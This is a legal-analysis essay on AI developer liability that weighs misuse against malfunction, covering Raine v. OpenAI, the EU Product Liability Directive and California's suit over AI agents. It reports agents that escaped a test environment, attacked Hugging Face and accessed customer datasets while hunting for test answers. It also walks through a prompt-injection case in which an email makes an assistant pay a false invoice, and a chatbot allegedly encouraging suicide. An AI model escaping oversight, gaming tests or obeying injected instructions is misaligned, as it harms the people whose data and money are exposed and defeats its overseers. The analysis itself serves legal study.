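Strict liability for every misuse would eliminate arguments about foreseeability. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth defends a similar rule in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023). He argues that among millions of users, somebody is certain to misuse a product, whatever the instructions. Only the manufacturer can reduce total misuse, by changing the design, so Wentworth would make the manufacturer pay.

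Wentworth adds that a company can still sell a product when it is liable for the harm the product causes. A car maker that had to pay for every crash would in effect become the driver's insurer, include the cost in the price of the car, and work harder to prevent crashes. Wentworth's historical example is workers' compensation, which made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Employers then added safety devices, and accident rates fell.

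Readers replied that malice differs from carelessness. A designer can make a lever permanently harder to pull by accident, but a thief will look for a way around any safeguard. The damage from a deliberate attack also has practically no limit, so a single event could bankrupt a firm whose product did more good than harm. And the victim can often prevent the harm more easily than the developer can. One reader pointed out that locking up an heirloom is easier than making a backpack that can't carry a stolen one.

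Wentworth then suggested that the manufacturer should pay the victim and recover the money from the wrongdoer. In the invoice case there is nobody to recover it from. Also, if the developer had to refund every false payment, the company would have little reason to go back to having a person approve payments.

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the legal case for strict liability in a 2024 essay for Lawfare and in a forthcoming article, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Nobody knows how to make an advanced model fully safe, so a developer could take every precaution a court would expect under negligence law and still expose the public to a serious risk without being liable for any resulting harm. Strict liability would make the developer count that risk as an expense before releasing the model.

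Ramakrishnan thinks a general rule of this kind would lead to results no court would accept. For example, a model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into and empty a cryptocurrency wallet. Another might make bulk email so much easier to send that a criminal reaches many more computers with malware. In each case the developer has only made a useful skill or task easier, and Ramakrishnan finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable for the crime. Ramakrishnan takes the same view of a developer that supplies a model to a university, which carelessly retrains it and so causes a wrong diagnosis.

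General-purpose models make the problem worse. The developer of a model that only drives cars can list most of the ways people might abuse it. A model that can write, program, give advice and operate other software has far more possible misuses, so its developer can foresee a smaller share of them and will find them harder to insure against. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about insurance and on cases like *O'Neil*, not on figures from insurers.

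Ramakrishnan's other main objection is that developers can't charge for all the good their models do. A feature might produce $10 million a year in benefits, of which the developer can collect only $2 million. People also misuse the feature, causing $5 million of harm a year that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society is $5 million better off with the feature. But under strict liability the developer would earn $2 million and pay out $5 million, so it would remove the feature. Under negligence it would keep the feature, and the victims would bear the $5 million loss.

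Wentworth would expect the developer to raise its price. That works if the people who benefit are customers willing to pay another $3 million or more, but not if most of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, such as patients whose doctor consulted a free chatbot. The share of the value they create that developers can collect probably differs a great deal between a corporate coding tool and free medical advice.

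Weil's answer is to keep strict liability and pay for the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. The legal economist Steven Shavell had earlier proposed the same combination. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular feature. In the example, a developer given a $50 million research grant would still be $3 million better off without the feature. Only a payment of more than $3 million, conditional on keeping the feature, would change its decision.

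Officials would have to set payments like this for a great many small choices, such as how freely a model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will create such a scheme soon, and thinks courts should not act as though one existed. If they did, a developer would have good reason to make its model refuse too often, or to stay out of the consumer market, where some users have mental health problems.

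This is a strong reply about incentives, but it leaves the victims of the misuse to bear the losses while most of the benefit goes to others. The judges in *Powell v. Fall*, an English case of 1880, thought this unjust. They held that if a dangerous machine can't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, its owner ought to stop using it. Ramakrishnan, who cites the case, answers that markets don't work so neatly and that liability has probably driven some valuable vaccines off the market.

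Strict liability could instead apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Weil and another legal scholar, Renee Henson, have argued for versions of this, but Ramakrishnan sees obstacles in existing law. Courts have generally imposed this kind of liability on people who carry out a dangerous activity, not on those who sell them the means to do it. The Restatement's comment on section 20 attributes the danger of guns to their improper use, not their sale. Section 20 also excludes activities in common usage, and the use of dangerous capabilities may soon be common.

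A legislature could override these rules, but it would still have to decide which capabilities counted. A model might be able to attack a power grid unaided, find flaws in sophisticated code, or find flaws only in simple code. Ramakrishnan argues that these abilities differ in how much risk of harm they create. A court hearing a negligence claim would already weigh that difference.

Ramakrishnan still rejects the idea that developers should have no liability for enabling misuse, calling it "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". He cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng as an example of the view that only specific applications should give rise to liability, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan doesn't settle how much developers should owe, and accepts that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early. But he would not protect a developer whose model helped a user commit suicide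 if readily available monitoring would have picked up strong signs of distress.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, gives the family's version of events, which OpenAI disputes.

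According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. From January 2025 it gave him detailed information about suicide methods. When he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts, it identified a medical emergency but continued the conversation. When he wrote that he wanted to leave out a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and stop him, it urged him not to. It also offered to draft a suicide note.

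The complaint traces this to changes in OpenAI's rules. In 2022, OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, it replaced the refusal with instructions to let users feel heard, not to leave the conversation, and not to encourage self-harm. In February 2025, it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The family's lawyers say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

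The parents bring seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over the design and one over the failure to warn, and two allege negligence on the same grounds. The negligence claims could still go ahead if a judge ruled that ChatGPT is not a product. The fifth claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law. The last two are a wrongful death claim, for the family's own loss, and a survival action, which continues the claims Adam could have brought. The parents also want the court to order safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

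In its November 2025 response, OpenAI argued that, to the extent anything "caused" Adam's death, the cause was wholly or partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Futurism. PC Gamer reported that the company also pointed to its usage policies, which its terms require users to follow and which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also cited a clause in its terms about users' reliance on the chatbot's output.

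OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it.

Of the kinds of misuse that OpenAI lists, "unforeseeable use" is the most important for a complete defence, but OpenAI's own policies weaken it, because banning a use is evidence that the company had thought of it. The terms also offer weak protection because California generally allows minors to cancel their contracts, and allows the heirs of a minor who has died to do so. The words "in whole or in part" suggest that OpenAI would fall back on asking for reduced damages if the misuse was foreseeable. Defendants routinely plead every defence they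 might need, so the list is poor evidence of which one OpenAI expects to succeed.

The argument about causation looks stronger. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide, sometimes even when the death was foreseeable. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's highest court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional, even if they could foresee his death. The Raines can answer that the counsellors only failed to prevent a suicide, while ChatGPT is alleged to have encouraged and assisted one.

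Much of the evidence supports both sides:

| What the parties point to | As misuse by the user | As a fault in the system |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policies banned use for self-harm | Adam used ChatGPT against its maker's rules | OpenAI foresaw this use and had to design for it |
| ChatGPT directed him to help over 100 times | He carried on despite repeated advice | It registered the danger and still continued |
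| He had suicidal thoughts before using it | The harm had an earlier cause | Vulnerable teenagers are foreseeable users |
| OpenAI told the model both to keep talking and not to encourage self-harm | OpenAI had forbidden the harmful answers | The instructions pulled the model in opposite directions |

It is also unclear whether the fault was a "malfunction". It could count as one if OpenAI wanted the model never to encourage self-harm and Adam partly wanted someone to stop him, because the model then did something neither of them wanted. But the family's lawyers deny that the death was "a glitch or unforeseen edge case" and blame deliberate design choices. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025). So the parents' main claim is that the product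 worked as designed and the design was dangerous, which fits neither misuse nor malfunction.

In an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined the lawsuit with 11 others on 3 February. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a judge could be assigned to the group, which also halted any steps toward deciding whether the claims were legally sound. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

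### When the user harms someone else

In *Raine*, the alleged misuser is also the victim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, which led to lawsuits over both a third party's death and a user's. According to the Daily Journal (2026), a case in state court centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and one in federal court on whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide. In April, the federal judge declined to pause the federal case because he doubted that the state case would settle everything.

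Both claims involve largely the same conversations with the chatbot, but they raise different legal problems. OpenAI can argue that someone else's crime caused Adams's death, so the court has to decide whether such violence was among the risks that made the chatbot's design wrongful. Adams's estate was not a party to Soelberg's agreement with OpenAI, so his breach of the terms is a weak defense to its claim. For Soelberg's own death, the terms and his conduct matter more, and courts' traditional reluctance to hold others liable for suicide is again relevant.

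In some claims, another person's misuse is the basis of the developer's liability. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend, who allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while it reinforced his delusions about her. The first claim in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) is negligent entrustment, which makes someone liable for giving a dangerous thing to a person who is likely to misuse it. If she can show that OpenAI knew he was likely to misuse ChatGPT, evidence of worse conduct by him makes her claim stronger.

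Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the alleged stalker's ChatGPT account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and didn't find OpenAI liable, but it shows that a developer can sometimes act against a known misuser with little difficulty, which a seller of knives can't do after the sale.

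OpenAI makes a different argument about the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The dispute is over what a developer has to foresee. OpenAI can easily predict that some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users will be violent, but it is much harder to predict which ones. A victim who challenges the design need only show that violence by some user was foreseeable, while one who says OpenAI should have warned somebody probably has to show that it could have foreseen violence by that particular user.

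### Proposals to shield developers

A legislature can make misuse a complete defence even when it was foreseeable, as Congress did for guns. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. It has exceptions, including for negligent entrustment and defective design. But if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, the design exception treats that crime as the only legal cause of the harm, however foreseeable it was.

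In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress, as part of a national AI law, bar states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. It also recommended that states keep their power to enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. These recommendations have no legal force, and it is unclear how the two would fit together. "Penalize" might mean only fines, or it might include damages in a tort case. If it includes damages, the first recommendation could conflict with the second, because tort law is a general law.

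If the shield did cover damages, it would protect the developer in the invoice case, since the attacker plainly broke the law. The developer would then have less reason to fix a weakness that security firms have already publicly described. The shield would protect OpenAI less in *Raine*, because suicide is not a crime in California and Adam was the user, not an outsider. The protection would depend on whether the person who misused the system broke the law, which has little to do with how careful the developer was.

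Illinois legislators considered another kind of limit on liability in 2026. Their bill, SB 3444, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for certain catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly. This goes further than Ramakrishnan's suggestion that judges screen out weak negligence claims, because the bill would protect careless developers even against strong ones.

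### Whether the misuse label is a loophole

Under ordinary tort law, calling a harm misuse protects a developer less than the distinction between misuse and malfunction suggests. If the misuse was foreseeable and the developer should have guarded against it, the developer is still liable under sections 19 and 34, and the product-misuse defence fails in California too. A jury could accept that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT and still find that OpenAI could have foreseen it.

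The misuse label can have more effect before a case reaches a jury. A judge who sees a chatbot as an ordinary product in the hands of a wrongdoer may rule that its developer owed no duty, and the victim may then never see the company's internal documents. Judges may rule this way even when the harm was foreseeable, as *Nally* and the car dealer cases show. Such rulings protect developers whose products teach useful skills that anyone might abuse. Without them, the developer of the coding tutor might have to defend itself in court over every student who turned to crime. But the rulings become a loophole if judges extend them to particular dangers that a developer knew about and could have reduced cheaply.

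A victim who is right about foreseeability still has to prove it, which takes experts, documents and time. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* suggests that negligence claims are likely to turn on causation, which the developer can dispute by pointing to the user's own history and choices. Giving up the word "misuse" would not remove that evidence. It would also do little to help the company in the invoice case, because the attack was foreseeable and the company's main difficulties are the economic-loss rule and its contract with the developer.

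## How proof of a malfunction helps the victim

A clear malfunction can save a victim some of the work of proving carelessness or a defect. US courts sometimes let a jury infer either one from the accident itself, and EU law has a similar presumption. The victim therefore has a reason to blame the harm on a malfunction, just as the developer has a reason to blame it on misuse.

### The ordinary burden of proof

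In a US civil case, the victim normally has two burdens. To meet the burden of production, the victim must present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in their favor. Otherwise, the judge ends the case before the jury decides anything. To meet the burden of persuasion, the victim must convince the jury that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. In a negligence case against an AI developer, the difficult part may be proving breach, meaning that the developer was careless.

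Most of the evidence of breach is inside the company, and some of it is in a model that nobody fully understands. The law professor Mark Geistfeld reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this opacity has led many scholars to conclude that victims will usually be unable to prove negligence or a defect. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about the worst cases. If a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide, there is probably evidence of carelessness for the family's lawyers to find.

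Proving carelessness costs money. Suppose a claim is worth $600,000, the victim has an even chance of winning, and the necessary experts cost $250,000. US litigants usually pay their own costs, so the victim would gain only $50,000 on average and might accept a low settlement or not sue at all. If the jury could infer carelessness from the chat transcript, and the experts' bill fell to $50,000, the average gain would rise to $250,000.

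Experts may also be hard to hire. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent groups that test models for dangerous abilities, and make up most of their staff. Many of these people probably still own shares in the developers, and their groups depend on the developers for access to the models.

### Res ipsa loquitur and the malfunction doctrine

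Courts have long let victims prove carelessness indirectly. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't show what the workers had done wrong, but the court accepted the fall itself as evidence of carelessness, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows when people handle them carefully. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

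One American version requires the victim to show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. That requirement fits AI badly. In the invoice case, the developer trained the assistant, the company gave it access to the money, and a stranger wrote the instructions. The more recent version, in the Restatement (Third), requires that accidents of this type ordinarily happen because a class of actors that includes the defendant was negligent. Ramakrishnan prefers this version but thinks judges need more guidance on which kinds of model behaviour meet it.

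Product liability has a similar rule that grew out of the same problem. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a bottle broke in a waitress's hand, and California's highest court upheld her award by inferring negligence from the accident. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but would have made the manufacturer liable even without negligence, partly because an injured person can rarely identify what caused a defect. Courts later adopted this rule, known as strict liability, for manufacturing defects.

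Under strict liability, the victim still had to prove that the product was defective. Many states accept the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect without proof of what the specific defect was. If a new blender shatters while its owner is making a milkshake, the owner does not have to show which part failed. Under the Restatement, the jury may infer a defect only if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and did not result solely from other causes.

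The word "solely" matters in mixed cases because another person's misuse defeats the inference only if it explains the harm by itself. In the invoice case, the attacker's email doesn't, since it would have done no harm if the assistant had ignored it. The company would have more trouble with the other condition, because the developer could argue that paying a false invoice is no sign of a defect when competent clerks do it too.

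### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine for negligence

Product liability covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as its sales agent on message boards. The agent confirms a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. Since the developer never sold or distributed the model, the brother has no product liability claim. He can sue for negligence, but he has to prove breach.

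Ramakrishnan would therefore bring the malfunction doctrine into negligence law. If a victim showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned, the jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. The developer could still offer evidence that it had taken care, and the jury could accept it. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find the developer careless unless the developer persuaded it otherwise. In both versions, the victim would still have to prove that the model's behaviour caused the harm.

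To define malfunction, Ramakrishnan develops two tests that courts could use separately or together. One is whether the behaviour would be a serious and harmful legal wrong, such as a crime or deliberate fraud, if a human did it. The other is whether the behaviour violated a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. Encouraging a user to commit suicide would count as a malfunction under both.

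The tests produce different results in the invoice case. A clerk tricked by a thief into paying a false invoice has committed no crime or fraud, so the assistant's payment probably passes the human-wrong test. It may fail the safety-expectation test, because companies surely expect an assistant not to take payment orders from strangers. The developer could reply that this expectation was never clear, since security firms had published warnings about such attacks.

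Even if the company won that argument, it would have evidence only of carelessness, and it would still face the economic-loss rule. To address this rule, Ramakrishnan separately proposes that developers owe a duty of care for some financial and emotional harm when a model violates a clear safety expectation. The company would probably need courts to adopt both proposals.

### Where a malfunction ends and useful information begins

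Two examples show how narrow Ramakrishnan wants the doctrine to be. In the first, a chatbot discusses suicide with a user at length and begins to encourage it, or agrees with the user's delusion that only his death can stop a global conspiracy. Ramakrishnan thinks the user's estate should plausibly be able to recover without proving fault.

In the other example, a user truthfully tells the chatbot that he is a lawyer researching AI liability. They discuss how a model might respond to a depressed person, and the chatbot gives him factual information about suicide. He later uses that information to kill himself. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer strictly liable. Strict liability here would again encourage developers to build models that refuse too often.

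The chatbot's information contributed to the death in both examples, so causation doesn't distinguish them. They differ in how the chatbot behaved, given what it had learned about the user. A human who gave a researcher the same facts would probably have done nothing wrong, while one who urged a desperate man to die might have committed a crime. Real conversations can move from one kind to the other over several months, as the family alleges happened in *Raine*, and a jury may have to decide when the chatbot's answers became a malfunction.

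Ramakrishnan makes a similar distinction for medical chatbots. If a chatbot invents plainly false information, it may be right to hold the developer liable without proof of fault. If it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, automatic liability would discourage developers from offering a useful service. Doctors also make reasonable diagnoses that prove mistaken, so the error alone is weak evidence that anybody was careless.

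One objection to the doctrine is that it could leave the public knowing less about how AI companies work. Victims who have to prove carelessness uncover internal documents, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the resulting harm to a company's reputation can deter it more than paying damages does. Victims have less reason to look for such documents if they can rely on a transcript. Ramakrishnan answers that it is arguably wrong to make people with strong claims bear extra costs for everyone else's benefit. These victims also still have a financial reason to investigate, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The early lawsuits support this to some extent, since several make detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

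A legislature could go further and make developers strictly liable for every clear malfunction. Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow rule of this kind but worries about disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion with the cautious release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it owns, so it has no financial reason to choose the cautious release. If careful developers can escape liability, caution might save it from bankruptcy. The malfunction doctrine preserves some of this incentive because it lets the developer counter the inference with evidence of care.

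### Geistfeld's perfection tax

Ramakrishnan also mentions another definition, under which a model malfunctions when it does something its developer specifically intended it not to do. This seems the simplest definition, since developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In July 2026, Geistfeld argued that basing the definition on developers' intentions would penalize them for trying to make AI safer.

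Geistfeld criticizes the Restatement (Third) on product liability, published in 1998. It defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, and Geistfeld says it treats malfunctions the same way. This works well enough for physical goods. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If the airbag inflates as intended and the passenger is hurt anyway, it has not departed from the design, so it has not malfunctioned.

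AI developers, however, often state their safety measures as outcomes to avoid, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended design is then the safe result, so any crash or unfiltered harmful content departs from it, however carefully the developer built the system. This makes the developer strictly liable for every failure of a measure it added to reduce harm, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax".

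Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions, and every answer would injure one person. The first developer has no filter, so 1,000 people are hurt. Because it never intended its model to refuse, each victim has to prove that the design was defective. The second developer adds a filter that stops 950 of the requests. The model answers the other 50 against the developer's intentions, so the developer is strictly liable for those injuries. At $10,000 an injury, it owes $500,000, even though its filter prevented $9.5 million of harm.

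On this definition, almost every misuse that a safety filter fails to stop is also a malfunction. The two-way split would then give victims a stronger claim against developers that had tried to prevent misuse than against those that hadn't. Developers would also have a reason to describe their intentions vaguely.

The tax may be smaller in practice. A victim can still sue a developer that has no filter, by arguing that leaving out a cheap one was a design defect. Courts may also refuse to treat the failures as manufacturing defects. Ramakrishnan notes that a manufacturing defect is generally a flaw in one item, not in a whole product line, and every user of a model typically gets the same one. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) notes that the 1998 Restatement has not been widely accepted in US states. But Geistfeld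 is leading the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so the argument may influence the next set of rules.

### Consumer expectations and the invoice case

Geistfeld would return to the older Restatement (Second), whose section 402A imposes strict liability for defective products. On Geistfeld's reading, a product is defective if it performs more dangerously than consumers would expect. Adequately warned consumers don't expect a filter to stop everything, so an injury doesn't automatically count as a malfunction, and adding a filter no longer makes the developer liable for every failure.

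In the invoice case, the result would depend largely on what the developer told the company. If the brochure advertised an assistant that pays bills unattended and did not mention hidden instructions, the company could argue that the assistant was more dangerous than any buyer would expect. If the developer had clearly warned that a stranger's email could trigger a payment, the company would have a much weaker claim. This makes some sense, because a company that knows about the danger can have a person approve payments. A vague sentence on page 40 of the manual presumably wouldn't be an adequate warning. A prominent warning might put buyers off, which would give the developer a commercial reason to fix the weakness.

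The test works less well if the money belonged to a client. The client never saw the warning and may not have known that the company used an assistant. Ramakrishnan criticises the consumer-expectations test for this reason. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), people harmed by the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of fertilizer allegedly used in the bomb. They hadn't bought the fertilizer, but a federal appeals court rejected their defect claim because they couldn't show that it was less safe than a farmer buying it would expect.

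Ramakrishnan would also count the expectations of third parties. This would help the client but make the test less predictable, since most people have no particular expectation about how an accounting assistant handles email. In any case, US product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to other property, not purely financial loss, so neither the company nor the client could easily use it to recover the money.

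### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces its 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states have until then to put it into national law. Victims sue under those national laws. If a state is late, victims there can't rely on the directive alone against a private developer, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

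Article 4 expressly makes software a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. This settles much of what US courts are still arguing about. Pure services and mere information are not products, and the line between software and a service is unclear. The European Law Institute, an independent body whose earlier proposals influenced the directive, suggests asking who is really using the software: who chose it, decides when it runs, gives it input and checks the result. On these criteria, the institute considers a companion chatbot a product.

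One of its examples separates software from information. A social media platform shows a user a home remedy for a skin disease, but the person who posted it typed eight hours instead of eight minutes. The user follows it and damages her skin. The platform's software only displayed the text, so the directive should not apply, just as it would not apply to a misprint in a book. If the platform's AI had written the remedy, its developer could be liable.

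Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this objectively, by what the public at large may expect, but must also consider the needs of the product's intended users, such as children. The maker's intentions do not determine whether a product is defective, so a filter that lets something through is not defective for that reason alone. But the directive requires courts to consider any failure of a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage. A firm that sells a separate filter against prompt injection could therefore face something like Geistfeld's perfection tax.

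The directive also treats warnings differently than Geistfeld does. Its recitals say that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. So a developer could not rely on a notice about prompt injection if the public was entitled to expect an assistant that resisted such attacks.

Several other parts of Article 7 are relevant to misuse. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the recitals includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. They must also consider how other products may foreseeably affect the product, whether it keeps learning after its release, and whether it meets safety-related cybersecurity requirements. A weakness that lets an attacker in can therefore be the defect. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply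 a security update while it still controls the software.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 makes this easier. According to the European Parliament's summary, a court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. It also presumes a defect if the victim shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence after a court order. If a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation once the victim has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

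The European Law Institute observes that calling a malfunction obvious requires some understanding of what the product should never do. A self-driving car that steers into a wall is an easy case. A skin-cancer app that misses one melanoma is harder, because no such app is always right and one error may be within the level of safety that people can expect. National courts will have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect that a chatbot will never encourage suicide. They will also apply their own rules on causation, so families in two member states could get different rulings over similar conversations.

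The company in the invoice case could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, so an individual client could not claim for the missing money either. The company would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to ease the burden of proof in negligence claims over AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

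The victim of the same attack could have a successful claim if the loss were different. Suppose a private person uses the assistant at home, and a stranger's email makes it delete her family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. Letting an email assistant read email is plainly foreseeable use, and deleting the photographs on a stranger's orders looks like an obvious malfunction. If the court disagreed, she could still argue that poor cybersecurity made the assistant defective. The developer could not reduce its liability to her merely because the attacker contributed to the harm.

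### When the defendant blames the AI

Defendants can also argue that an AI system malfunctioned. If a client sued the company over the false invoice, the company might say that the assistant had acted on its own, since no employee had approved or wanted the payment. A developer might say that the model had learned the behaviour in training and that no engineer had put it there. Both statements could be true, but if a court accepted them as a defence, firms could escape liability by giving an AI system more independence and checking it less.

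California has barred this defence since the start of 2026. According to Ramakrishnan, AB 316 prohibits defendants from asserting an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. The law covers those who developed, modified or used the system, so it would apply to both the developer and the company.

AB 316 does not make either of them liable or presume that a malfunction was anyone's fault. The client would still have to prove negligence or another ground for the claim. Defendants also keep their other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so the company can still blame the attacker, though it may no longer blame the assistant.

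Developers could use the remaining argument about foreseeability to revive part of the barred defence. A developer's lawyer who is barred from arguing that the model acted autonomously can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do, and may call the same expert to give much the same evidence. Judges will have to separate the two arguments. This should be fairly easy for prompt injection, which developers already know about, and harder for behaviour that nobody has seen before.

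## Harm done by AI agents that nobody misused

An AI agent can do serious harm while it is working well. If the quickest way to finish a task is to deceive somebody or break into a computer, a capable agent may do that even though nobody asked it to. This counts as a malfunction because neither the developer nor the user wanted it, even though nothing in the system has broken. The harm often comes from an ability that the developer worked hard to create.

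Courts may struggle with such cases because many of the wrongs they resemble, such as fraud, require intent, and it is unclear whether an AI system can intend anything in the legal sense.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident of this kind. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

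No customer or outsider had told the agents to do this. OpenAI was their developer, deployer and user, so it has nobody in another role to blame.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, deliberately removed or left out safeguards while experimenting, and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Like the Raines' lawyers, Bonta blames people's decisions. AB 316 would probably stop OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense in any case.

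Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The number is limited evidence that OpenAI could have predicted the July attack. Incidents it discovered only after July don't show this, and "losing control" might cover anything from a brief unauthorized connection to a full intrusion. Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents, so the state may not know how serious most of them were.

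One of the state's two legal claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. California courts judge such a claim by whether the practice is likely to deceive the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive, and the agents' intentions are irrelevant.

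The other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. A California appeal court applied this law to a dangerous product in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), when it held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes though they knew it was dangerous. That may be why Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI could answer that lead paint was in many homes, while this attack hit one company. Bonta argues that any product or service that relies on a computer system or the internet could be at risk next time.

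The fines could be small. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. The claim about misleading statements could be worth far more, because California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a business misled. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders he wants, which would change how the company tests models, may matter most.

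OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards. The company also said it had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

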